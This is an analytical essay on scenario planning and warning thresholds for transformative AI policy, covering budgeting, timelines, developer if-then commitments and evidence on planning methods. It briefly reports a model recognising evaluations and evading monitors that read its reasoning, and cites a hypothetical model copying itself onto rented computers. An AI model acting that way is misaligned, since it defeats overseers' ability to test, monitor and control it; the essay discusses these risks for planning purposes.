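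Two other results would matter for budgets if a larger study confirmed them. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once. A government that paid for half of them might therefore get much less than half the benefit, which is a serious objection to spreading money evenly. The raters also thought governments would find it harder to improvise in some crises than in others. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could do without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Early spending may therefore matter most for loss of control and concentration of power.

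The ratings behind the method's ranking leave out how much each capability costs to acquire. The first measures that Mengesha and colleagues recommend are cheap. They include naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that officials have working contacts with AI developers and allied regulators.

### Whether to plan mainly for early AI

Convergence Analysis concentrates on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives early because they leave little time to prepare. This reason is incomplete, because a scenario can be very dangerous and still offer few chances to reduce the danger. A stronger argument is that extra work may achieve more in these scenarios than in others.

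In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) notes that nobody knows how much work AI safety will require; it might be ten researcher-years or 10,000. He suggests that under this much uncertainty, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The value of one more researcher-year is then inversely proportional to the total. If the problem will receive 100 researcher-years before early AI arrives but 1,000 before late AI arrives, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the early scenario.

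People working today also have a better idea of what would help if AI arrives soon. Cotton-Barratt combines these considerations with the probabilities:

value of early work ÷ value of later work = (p₁ ÷ p₂) × (n₁ ÷ n₂) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)

The subscript 1 stands for early AI and 2 for later AI. For each scenario, p is its probability, n is the relevance of present work to it, and r is the total work the problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought early AI much less likely, but by their estimates extra work on it was still about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI.

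This calculation assumes that work done now does not affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work now attracts more work later, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase whenever AI arrives. The value of another year's work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem, because a year adds a larger percentage to a small total. The median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work as early AI. This raises the ratio to 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and favoured a portfolio of separate efforts, with somewhat more attention to early AI.

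The estimates came from a few colleagues and varied enormously. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. The estimates are also out of date. "Early" meant before 2035, and the median estimate put arrival by then at only about a fifth as likely as arrival in the following 50 years. Many forecasters now expect much earlier dates, which raises the first ratio, but far more people now work on early AI, which lowers the last one.

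Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) sets out the opposing case. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time allows people who work on AI risk to train researchers, build organisations and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow two- to sixfold. Growth makes each additional researcher less valuable, as Cotton-Barratt argues, but it also increases the number of researchers available.

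Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Its two estimators put the value of a future without a takeover about 30–50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because they thought a tiny group was more likely to seize power if AI arrived very early. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger reduction, but donors probably cannot, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. The estimators admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed their ranking of the two scenarios.

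The invented table can show why the chance of changing the outcome matters so much. Loss-of-control research scored 9 in the fast future on the assumption that it would finish in time. If unfinished research would achieve nothing and the chance of finishing is below 44%, the expected score in that future falls below coordination's score of 4, and coordination becomes the better programme in every scenario. Evidence that fast progress was more likely would then give the officials no reason to choose the research, unless they could find research that would finish sooner.

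Some other considerations favour preparing for early AI, and others favour preparing for late AI. Planners who prepare for early AI can change their plans if it does not arrive, but those who prepare only for late AI may have no chance to adjust if it comes early. However, a treaty or a new field of research may take many years to build, and nobody can rush it at the end. Late scenarios may also be neglected. One answer in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that people might stop working on AI safety after a long period of disappointing progress. Cotton-Barratt's assumption that later AI will receive far more work would then be wrong.

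Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. He gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A short project may still be better because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, but the risk of being too late often reduces a project's value less than people assume.

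Ord thinks the world does too little to prepare for early AI, while people already working on AI risk may do too little work whose benefits come later. In an interview with Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he advised governments to hedge against early AI and also build institutions and treaties that may take many years. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, finds the arguments for early AI slightly stronger and suggests focusing on dates around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. He also thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI developers concentrating on very early scenarios and school pupils on later ones.

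This dispute is mostly about where one more researcher or donation would do the most good, and the most useful conclusion from it seems to be that people should specialise. A government can employ specialists in both early and later AI, and it will probably still exist in 2045. Its case for preparing for early AI is strongest for measures that can take effect within a year or two, and weak for programmes that would predictably finish too late.

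### Testing one policy or one developer's plan

Planners sometimes need to know whether a single policy would keep working as AI develops. Hua and Belfield examined this question for European Union competition law, which regulators might use to restrain powerful AI companies. CSER's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a summary published by a Cambridge research centre, reports that the law would remain a strong tool in some scenarios but could become much weaker in others. According to the version on Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, one condition for effective enforcement is that the law can remedy a breach in a way that addresses the harm, which a fine on a company that already dominates AI might not do.

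Convergence Analysis counts 486 combinations in the study, based on four factors with three states each and one with six. Testing the law against each state separately would take only 18 judgements, while testing it against every pair of states from different factors would take 126. Testing the pairs would be a reasonable compromise for an important law, although it could miss failures that require three factors.

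This kind of test shows where a policy needs support, but not whether it is worth funding. Competition law might work in most scenarios, yet another programme might prevent more harm in every scenario. The officials need at least one alternative to compare with the policy before they can calculate regret.

Anthropic first used its three levels of safety difficulty (optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic) in 2023 to plan its own research. According to Convergence Analysis, the company aimed in all three scenarios to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to tell how safe a system is. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques would help developers build beneficial systems, and the tests would show that those systems were safe. In the intermediate scenario, the techniques might prevent a catastrophe. In the pessimistic scenario, the failure of the techniques would be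 a sign that the problem could not be solved, and the tests would help convince others of this.

Research on testing looks robust in this plan because it has a use in every future. In the pessimistic future, however, its use is to convince others, which helps only if they stop or slow down. Whether they do depends on competition, which is not a factor in the three scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A planner using the 2023 scenarios today would need to split the pessimistic one in two, by whether the leading developers could agree to stop.

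### Working back from a good outcome

Planners can also begin with a future they want and ask what would bring it about. Convergence Analysis uses the term "theory of victory" for a pathway by which humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and suggests that planning for one may be easier than planning to avoid a long list of disasters. It proposes that such a theory should be plausible and sustainable, and should guide action.

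Sustainability is a demanding condition because even a small annual risk adds up. If a treaty held the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, the total risk over a century would be about 63%. If the annual risk started at 1% but fell by a twentieth every year, the total would never exceed about 18%. A treaty that holds risk steady may still be worth having if it gives people time to develop something better, and Convergence Analysis accepts that planners may have to begin with a more achievable goal.

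A plan that starts from a successful outcome may depend on a favourable scenario without making this clear. Some routes to success, such as strong international regulation, could guide action in many scenarios, while others work only if AI turns out to be easy to make safe. Planners should therefore test each route in the scenarios where its main assumption fails. A route that works in only one scenario may still deserve funding, but funders should recognise that they are betting on that scenario.

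### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Like Kahn and the Government Office for Science, Mengesha and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios, because doing so would bring back the forecasting problem their method is meant to avoid. They acknowledge that this is not neutral. Planners who count the scenarios in which a capability helps give each scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the result as probabilities would.

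Suppose the officials in the invented example divide the slow and open future into two scenarios, one with cheap AI and one with expensive AI, and each programme scores the same in both. With four equally weighted scenarios, misuse defence averages 5, coordination 4 and loss-of-control research 3.25. Misuse defence moves from a tie for second place to first, even though nobody has learned anything about the future. Worst-case choice and least maximum regret avoid this problem, because a duplicate scenario adds no new lowest score or largest regret. But both methods can give a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one.

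Sarma and colleagues recommend concentrating on plausible, consequential scenarios that require preparation. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This advice is sensible for deciding which emergencies need a plan, because an initial plan takes fairly few resources. It is less helpful for deciding how to divide a large budget among several plausible emergencies. Judging plausibility also means judging probability, since planners have to reject some futures as too unlikely.

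Under deep uncertainty, using probabilities to exclude scenarios at the start could rule out a serious AI risk on the basis of a very poor estimate. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. They also cite COVID-19 as a warning against planning for the most likely threat. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without having symptoms. Because the register was right to rank pandemics highly, this example better supports planning for several kinds of pandemic than abandoning probabilities.

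Officials would do better to introduce probabilities after they have scored their options and found the threshold at which their decision would change. They can then ask forecasters whether the chance of a future that is both fast and centralised is above that threshold, which is 37.5% unless checking their other assumptions changes it. The question has to cover both conditions together, because a forecast of fast progress alone would give too high a figure. If the answers range from 10% to 60%, they do not settle the choice. The officials could then divide the budget equally among the three programmes, provided each can still work on a third of the money. This would reduce the maximum regret, though the expected value would be slightly lower if the futures were equally likely.

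## Setting warning signs and revising the plan

Officials who cannot agree on the chance of a fast and centralised future may divide their budget equally for now, but they can decide in advance which observations, or signposts, would make them change the split.

### From an assumption to an action

A signpost helps only if somebody knows what to do when it appears. Planners can tie one to a plan in five steps:

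1. State an assumption that the plan depends on, such as "AI will not be able to run long projects alone before 2030".
2. Name an observation that would overturn it.
3. Set a threshold, including who measures it and how.
4. Assign an action to a body that has the power to take it.
5. Work out how long the action needs, and move the threshold earlier to allow for that time.

Flood defence illustrates the last step. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Dutch flood planning is one of the fields where planners monitor conditions and adapt instead of relying on a prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city's defences can cope with a 60 cm rise in sea level and that a new barrier takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the city has to start building when the rise reaches 45 cm, or 30 cm if the rate is 2 cm a year. The planners need to measure how fast the sea is rising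 and recalculate the threshold when the rate changes, but they do not need to predict the sea level in 2100.

Assigning the action is harder for AI because often no organization is clearly responsible. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. A government can work out now who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need to have the computers shut down. If any of these is missing, a warning would achieve little.

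A signpost also has to differ between scenarios. The Government Office for Science asks users of its scenarios what they would need to monitor to know which future was approaching, and its descriptions of AI capability in 2030 suggest some answers. In its slowest trajectory, AI completes software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days, but remains limited at open-ended work and at retaining skills it learns after deployment. Success at long software tasks alone therefore would not rule out a slowdown, and success at open-ended work would be better evidence against one. Neither would distinguish the Slow Burn scenario from Open Frontier, because both share this trajectory, so a cyber agency would have to monitor something else, such as whether attackers were outpacing defenders.

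### Which policies depend on timing

Some policies need no signpost because they make sense whenever transformative AI arrives. In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues include in this group technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, the tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AI will advance quickly, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes it will not. They recommend stating these assumptions openly and reviewing them as evidence arrives.

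It also matches different policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue steadily, since stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses and wages, but governments have to prepare it beforehand, because retraining programmes and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up. A labour ministry therefore needs an early signpost for when to start building these programmes and a later one for when to start providing the help.

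The language models GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the RAND report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Readers can still judge the recommendations on their merits, but all three models come from companies whose products the report discusses.

The report's two example triggers for revising the assumptions behind slower scenarios are that AI can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks, or that AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Both are more concrete than most warnings about AI, but the report does not specify who would measure them or, for the first, how often AI would have to succeed.

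### How close the triggers are

The first trigger may be close. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, AI will reach two-week tasks around March 2027 and four-week tasks around the end of June.

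By other measurements, the trigger is much further away. METR's headline figure is usually the length of task that AI completes half the time. Faisal also summarises Naam's analysis of internal company data, which uses an 80% success rate on real tasks. At that rate, AI completes tasks that would take a person only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Two working weeks are 300 times as long as 16 minutes, so reaching them would take a little over eight doublings, or about two and a half years even at METR's pace. If a government adopted RAND's first trigger without choosing a measure, its advisers could disagree in 2027 about whether it had been met.

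Hours of human work are also an uneven scale for measuring AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Planners who extend a trend towards a threshold should check that it does not rely on rapid progress through the range from two to 30 minutes.

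The nearest published measure for the second trigger is Anthropic's index. The company reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. On that path, Claude's share would probably pass 50% within months of the first trigger.

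But "leads" and "substantially automates" may not mean the same thing, and the percentage depends on what is counted. If AI writes all the code and runs all the experiments while people choose every research question, it might do most of the work by hours but make none of the main decisions. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found a similar weakness in November, when it asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that the best model was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. For a planner worried about AI taking over research, progress on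 this task may be a better signpost than another doubling in the length of coding tasks, although METR has only a few such tests.

### Allowing for the time an action needs

Because task lengths grow exponentially, lead time affects an AI threshold far more than it affects the flood barrier. Suppose a government wants emergency powers in place before AI can complete a software project of 160 hours, about a working month, and its parliament needs a year to pass them. If the length doubles every *d* months and the action takes *L* months, then

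threshold = 160 hours ÷ 2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so the government should act when AI reaches 16-hour tasks. If doubling took twice as long, it could wait until about 50 hours. AI can now complete tasks of roughly 40 hours, so the government has missed the first threshold but not the second. On the faster trend, it has about seven months left and would need a shorter bill or temporary powers.

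Measurement also takes time. If officials need three months to get a reliable result, the threshold on the faster trend drops from 16 hours to about nine. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. On the faster trend, the length could grow tenfold between annual readings.

### Measures that make poor triggers

A test stops giving useful warnings once most good systems score close to the maximum. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Many later models have scored in the high 80s. A warning threshold of 85% would have been reached in 2023 and provided no further information. A threshold of 95% might not have been reached even as AI improved greatly at other tasks.

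RAND's list of indicators has already run into this problem. Early in 2026 it described AI as well below expert level on the FrontierMath mathematics test, but by September AI had scored 94%. Test designers can add harder problems, as METR did in November with much longer tasks. However, the human completion times for METR's new tasks are mostly estimates, so the longer scale is less precise.

A developer's measures of itself have a different weakness. The developer decides what counts as research, what "leads" means and when to publish, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work in its index. A developer may also have reasons to prefer a particular answer, since a high figure could impress investors and a low one could discourage regulation. Sarma and colleagues still think developers are best placed to track automation, because outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs.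 A sensible compromise is for developers to collect the data and outsiders to check it.

METR's study of Anthropic was a serious attempt at this. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 staff and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages. Their access also let them discount some claims. In informal polls, staff said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a speedup for one person does not mean the same speedup for the whole company.

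But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check but argues, in a statement ETV Bharat published in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details could show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger. That is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but not from a government, which could read it in confidence. Zvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence. For now, outside evaluators get only the access that companies choose to give them, as Mother Jones points out in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

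A measure that every developer reported in the same way would make models easier to compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Zvi welcomes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but notes that scores also depend on a developer's data and on how it divides text into units. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns in later training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, so a trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the rapid progress made in the nearly three years between them.

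### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic's reports on its own research show how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. In its public report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

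METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but says those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' later findings, thinks Anthropic has crossed the line its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own assessment within weeks.

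The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's November estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's test scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result also depends on the period chosen for comparison, and METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

With this much uncertainty, the burden of proof matters more than the threshold. Suppose the uncertainty stays proportional to the estimate. If the company has to act only once it is confident that the acceleration exceeds two, it can wait until the estimate is about 2.5, when the lower end of the interval reaches two. If it has to act unless it is confident that the acceleration is below two, it must act once the estimate reaches about 1.4. If a policy sets a factor of two but doesn't specify which rule applies, whoever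 interprets the result can choose the rule.

### If-then commitments in 2026

Several AI developers have adopted if-then commitments, which are promises to take specified measures if their systems reach specified thresholds. These commitments don't require predicting when AI will become dangerous. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a developer has crossed one.

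In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may build equally dangerous AI. But the competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Planners who had treated the pledge as a safeguard in their racing scenarios should have removed it in February.

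OpenAI kept its threshold, and crossing it changed how the company released its models but did not stop the releases. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, then began releasing it within days, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Its next release, as Zvi describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, included two models at the Critical level for cybersecurity, one of which was also the first that OpenAI had released publicly at its High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI reported applying its strongest safeguards yet. Its conduct did not support the assumption that it would withhold a model classified as Critical.

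The same release gives reason to doubt the tests behind such thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a reassuring score may not reflect how it behaves outside tests.

### False alarms, late alarms and moving thresholds

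Lowering the threshold for a warning sign reduces the risk of a late alarm but produces more false ones. False alarms use up money, and officials who have twice prepared for an emergency that never came may ignore the third warning. A late alarm can leave no time to act. METR published its judgement about Anthropic's July models just over 16 weeks after the date it applied to, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in about that time.

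Planners can reduce both problems by attaching small, reversible actions to early thresholds and more disruptive ones to later thresholds. For example, a government might draft emergency legislation and check its contacts at AI companies when AI can do day-long tasks. It might introduce the legislation when AI can do week-long tasks, and restrict the most capable systems only if independent tests also showed that AI could do open-ended research. A false alarm at the first stage would waste only some drafting time.

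Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses. They note that AI has passed many remarkable milestones without any single one changing policy dramatically, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. But if everything is left to discretion, officials under pressure can always find a reason to wait. It seems best to make the review automatic and leave the most drastic actions to judgement, with a deadline for the decision and a requirement that officials publish their reasons if they do nothing.

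Thresholds sometimes need to change because the measure has reached its ceiling or the danger turns out to be elsewhere. A planner can guard against self-serving changes by setting the procedure for revisions in advance. The developer or ministry that a threshold constrains should not be able to change it alone, and a new threshold should not apply to a system that has already crossed the old one. If OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to raise a limit for its next model, it would then have to persuade an outside body before the test results came in.

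## What the evidence says about whether scenario planning works

Researchers have fairly good evidence that scenario planning changes people's minds, a little evidence that it makes their judgement more accurate, and almost none on whether it improves results. A ministry that has put a good deal of staff time into building scenarios, dividing its budget and setting signposts may have changed what its officials think without improving their judgement, or improved their judgement without improving what happens to the country.

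### Experiments with students

Early experiments were about overconfidence. If someone gives ten ranges and is 90% sure that each contains the true figure, about nine should. Usually far fewer do, because people make their ranges too narrow. In experiments Schoemaker reported in 1993, MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

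Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow. Schoemaker also had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges because they had thought about the questions for longer. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had a control group and found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had used none.

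*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the control group or the students' familiarity with the subject may explain the difference. If familiarity is the reason, the second result is more worrying for AI, because officials planning for transformative AI are also forecasting social change they have never seen before.

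Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may prefer a policy that saves 80 of 100 jobs to one that loses 20. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues describe the measure of quality as self-reported, so the students may only have felt better about their decisions.

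### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues took the research outside the classroom, running one-day workshops for three American transport bodies that wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included company executives, government planners and consultants. Each expert judged the investments a few days beforehand, then read one scenario and discussed it with others who had read the same one. Each group voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. All the groups then compared their results, and the experts judged the investments again.

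| Host | What the experts judged | Judgements compared | Result after seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% changed, but overall confidence did not change significantly |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% changed, but average confidence stayed at 81% |
| Federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | The share choosing the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

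Many experts therefore changed their minds without becoming more or less confident overall. In the port workshop, experts who had studied a single scenario tended to shift their judgements towards what their group had found in it. When they changed their judgement of an investment that the group had found useful, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the group had found the investment wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% for all changed judgements.

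The researchers assigned the experts to scenarios at random within each type of employer, so an expert's advice on a 30-year investment seems to have depended partly on which scenario he or she received. But the evidence is partly circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. If a persuasive colleague talked a group into supporting a rail line, its members would both vote for it and judge it more favourably afterwards, regardless of their scenario.

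After reading one scenario, experts changed 71% of their judgements overall, but only 37% of those they had been certain of. If the most certain experts were also the most overconfident, the exercise had less effect on the people who most needed it.

None of the workshops had a control group, because the hosts wanted to use everyone's advice. Some participants would have changed their answers on a second questionnaire anyway, and a day of discussion with other experts might have changed more answers even without scenarios. The statistical tests also treated the judgements as independent, although the 351 in the third workshop came from 27 people. This makes the shift towards flexibility less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

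Even if the shift is real, it may not be an improvement. Keeping options open takes money and time. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many experts may have stayed with specific projects because they thought the need was urgent. If so, the experts may have been right, since American engineers had rated much of the country's infrastructure as poor.

### Checking forecasts against events

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence on accuracy, because it compares forecasts with what happened. In the first year of the tournament, the researchers randomly assigned almost 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each training took about 45 minutes. The forecasters then gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before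 2012, and the researchers scored them on 85 questions.

Scenario training and probability training both helped, but probability training helped more. The published statistics imply that scenario training improved accuracy by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect but a good one for 45 minutes of training. In the table below, 0 is a perfect score, and someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

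| Average error | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Scenario training seems to have helped most when a question had just opened and forecasters knew little. By the last week, scenario-trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams. This is mildly encouraging for long-range planning, where information is always scarce. But the average question stayed open for only 102 days, and skill at forecasting over a few months may not carry over to events several years away.

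The training was also quite different from a planning exercise. It taught people to imagine more possibilities, but also warned them against predicting too much change, telling incoherent stories and giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Everyone in the group received both parts, so the experiment cannot show whether imagining futures helped or whether the warnings produced all of the improvement.

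### Results that nobody has tested

No experiment described so far measured whether scenario planning improved an organisation's results. One field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may be more likely to use them. Company results also depend on many things besides the planning method. An experiment could address these problems by randomly choosing which of many similar organisations use scenario planning, but few governments or companies would let a researcher choose how they plan.

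In a review of the literature, Frith and Tapinos (2020) conclude that most publications describe how to carry out scenario planning and assert that it is effective, but few show how a particular step produces a particular outcome or why planners should include that step. *Polyscene*, whose program generated the war and shipping scenarios described earlier, also reports mixed evidence on whether scenario planning reduces bias.

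*Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024) combines four systematic reviews of scenario planning that involved the public or experts. It covers only climate adaptation, where planners can at least draw on well-tested physical models. Such a synthesis can identify common practices, but it cannot supply controlled comparisons that the original studies did not make. Nobody has published a trial in which independent judges compared plans for transformative AI from officials who used scenarios with plans from officials who did not.

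### How detail misleads

The main psychological objection is that adding detail to a story can make it feel more likely while making it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982 they asked two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance of events in the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

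The second answer should have been lower, because every future with both events is also a future with the suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by providing a reason for it. A good scenario persuades in the same way, by adding causes until each event seems to follow from the last, but every cause is another thing that has to happen. If a story makes 20 claims, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has only about a 1% chance of being true.

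Philip Tetlock found a related problem when he took political experts through scenario exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Someone who bet at those odds would pay £158 for a set of tickets that would pay out £100 in total.

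Dividing every probability by 1.58 would make them sum to 1, but it would restore the experts' original beliefs only if the exercise had inflated every probability in the same proportion. Caplan reports that the experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. The experts most affected were "foxes" judging their own specialism. Foxes, Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory, were usually the better forecasters.

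Schoemaker thought that scenarios help by exploiting one set of biases, including the tendency to find detailed stories likely, to counteract others, such as overconfidence. Whether this makes a person's estimates more accurate depends on where they start. If a future has a 10% chance, an official who moves from 1% to 12% after reading a vivid story becomes more accurate, while one who moves from 10% to 20% becomes less accurate. The same workshop may therefore help an AI sceptic in a finance ministry and mislead a specialist in AI risk.

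### Contrasting scenarios and adding forecasts

Planners usually reply that they always present more than one scenario. A second scenario with a different outcome should make the first less convincing, and the transport workshops give this some support, since experts moved towards more flexible strategies after comparing several scenarios. But Tetlock's experts also considered many futures, and that was when the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 100%. Comparing scenarios may keep people from fixing on one, but they may still overestimate how likely each one is.

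A stronger remedy is to have some people write the scenarios and others estimate the probabilities. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed using scenarios to find short-term questions whose answers would show which future was approaching, then having forecasters answer them and update their answers. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) presents this combination as a way to avoid being surprised by rare events while still prioritizing preparations.

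Officials using the British scenarios could ask forecasters whether, by the end of 2027, a freely downloadable model will match the best closed model of six months earlier, and whether attackers will shut down a national payment system. A "yes" to both would favour Open Frontier over Slow Burn. Forecasters can answer without believing either scenario, and they can check their accuracy within a year or two.

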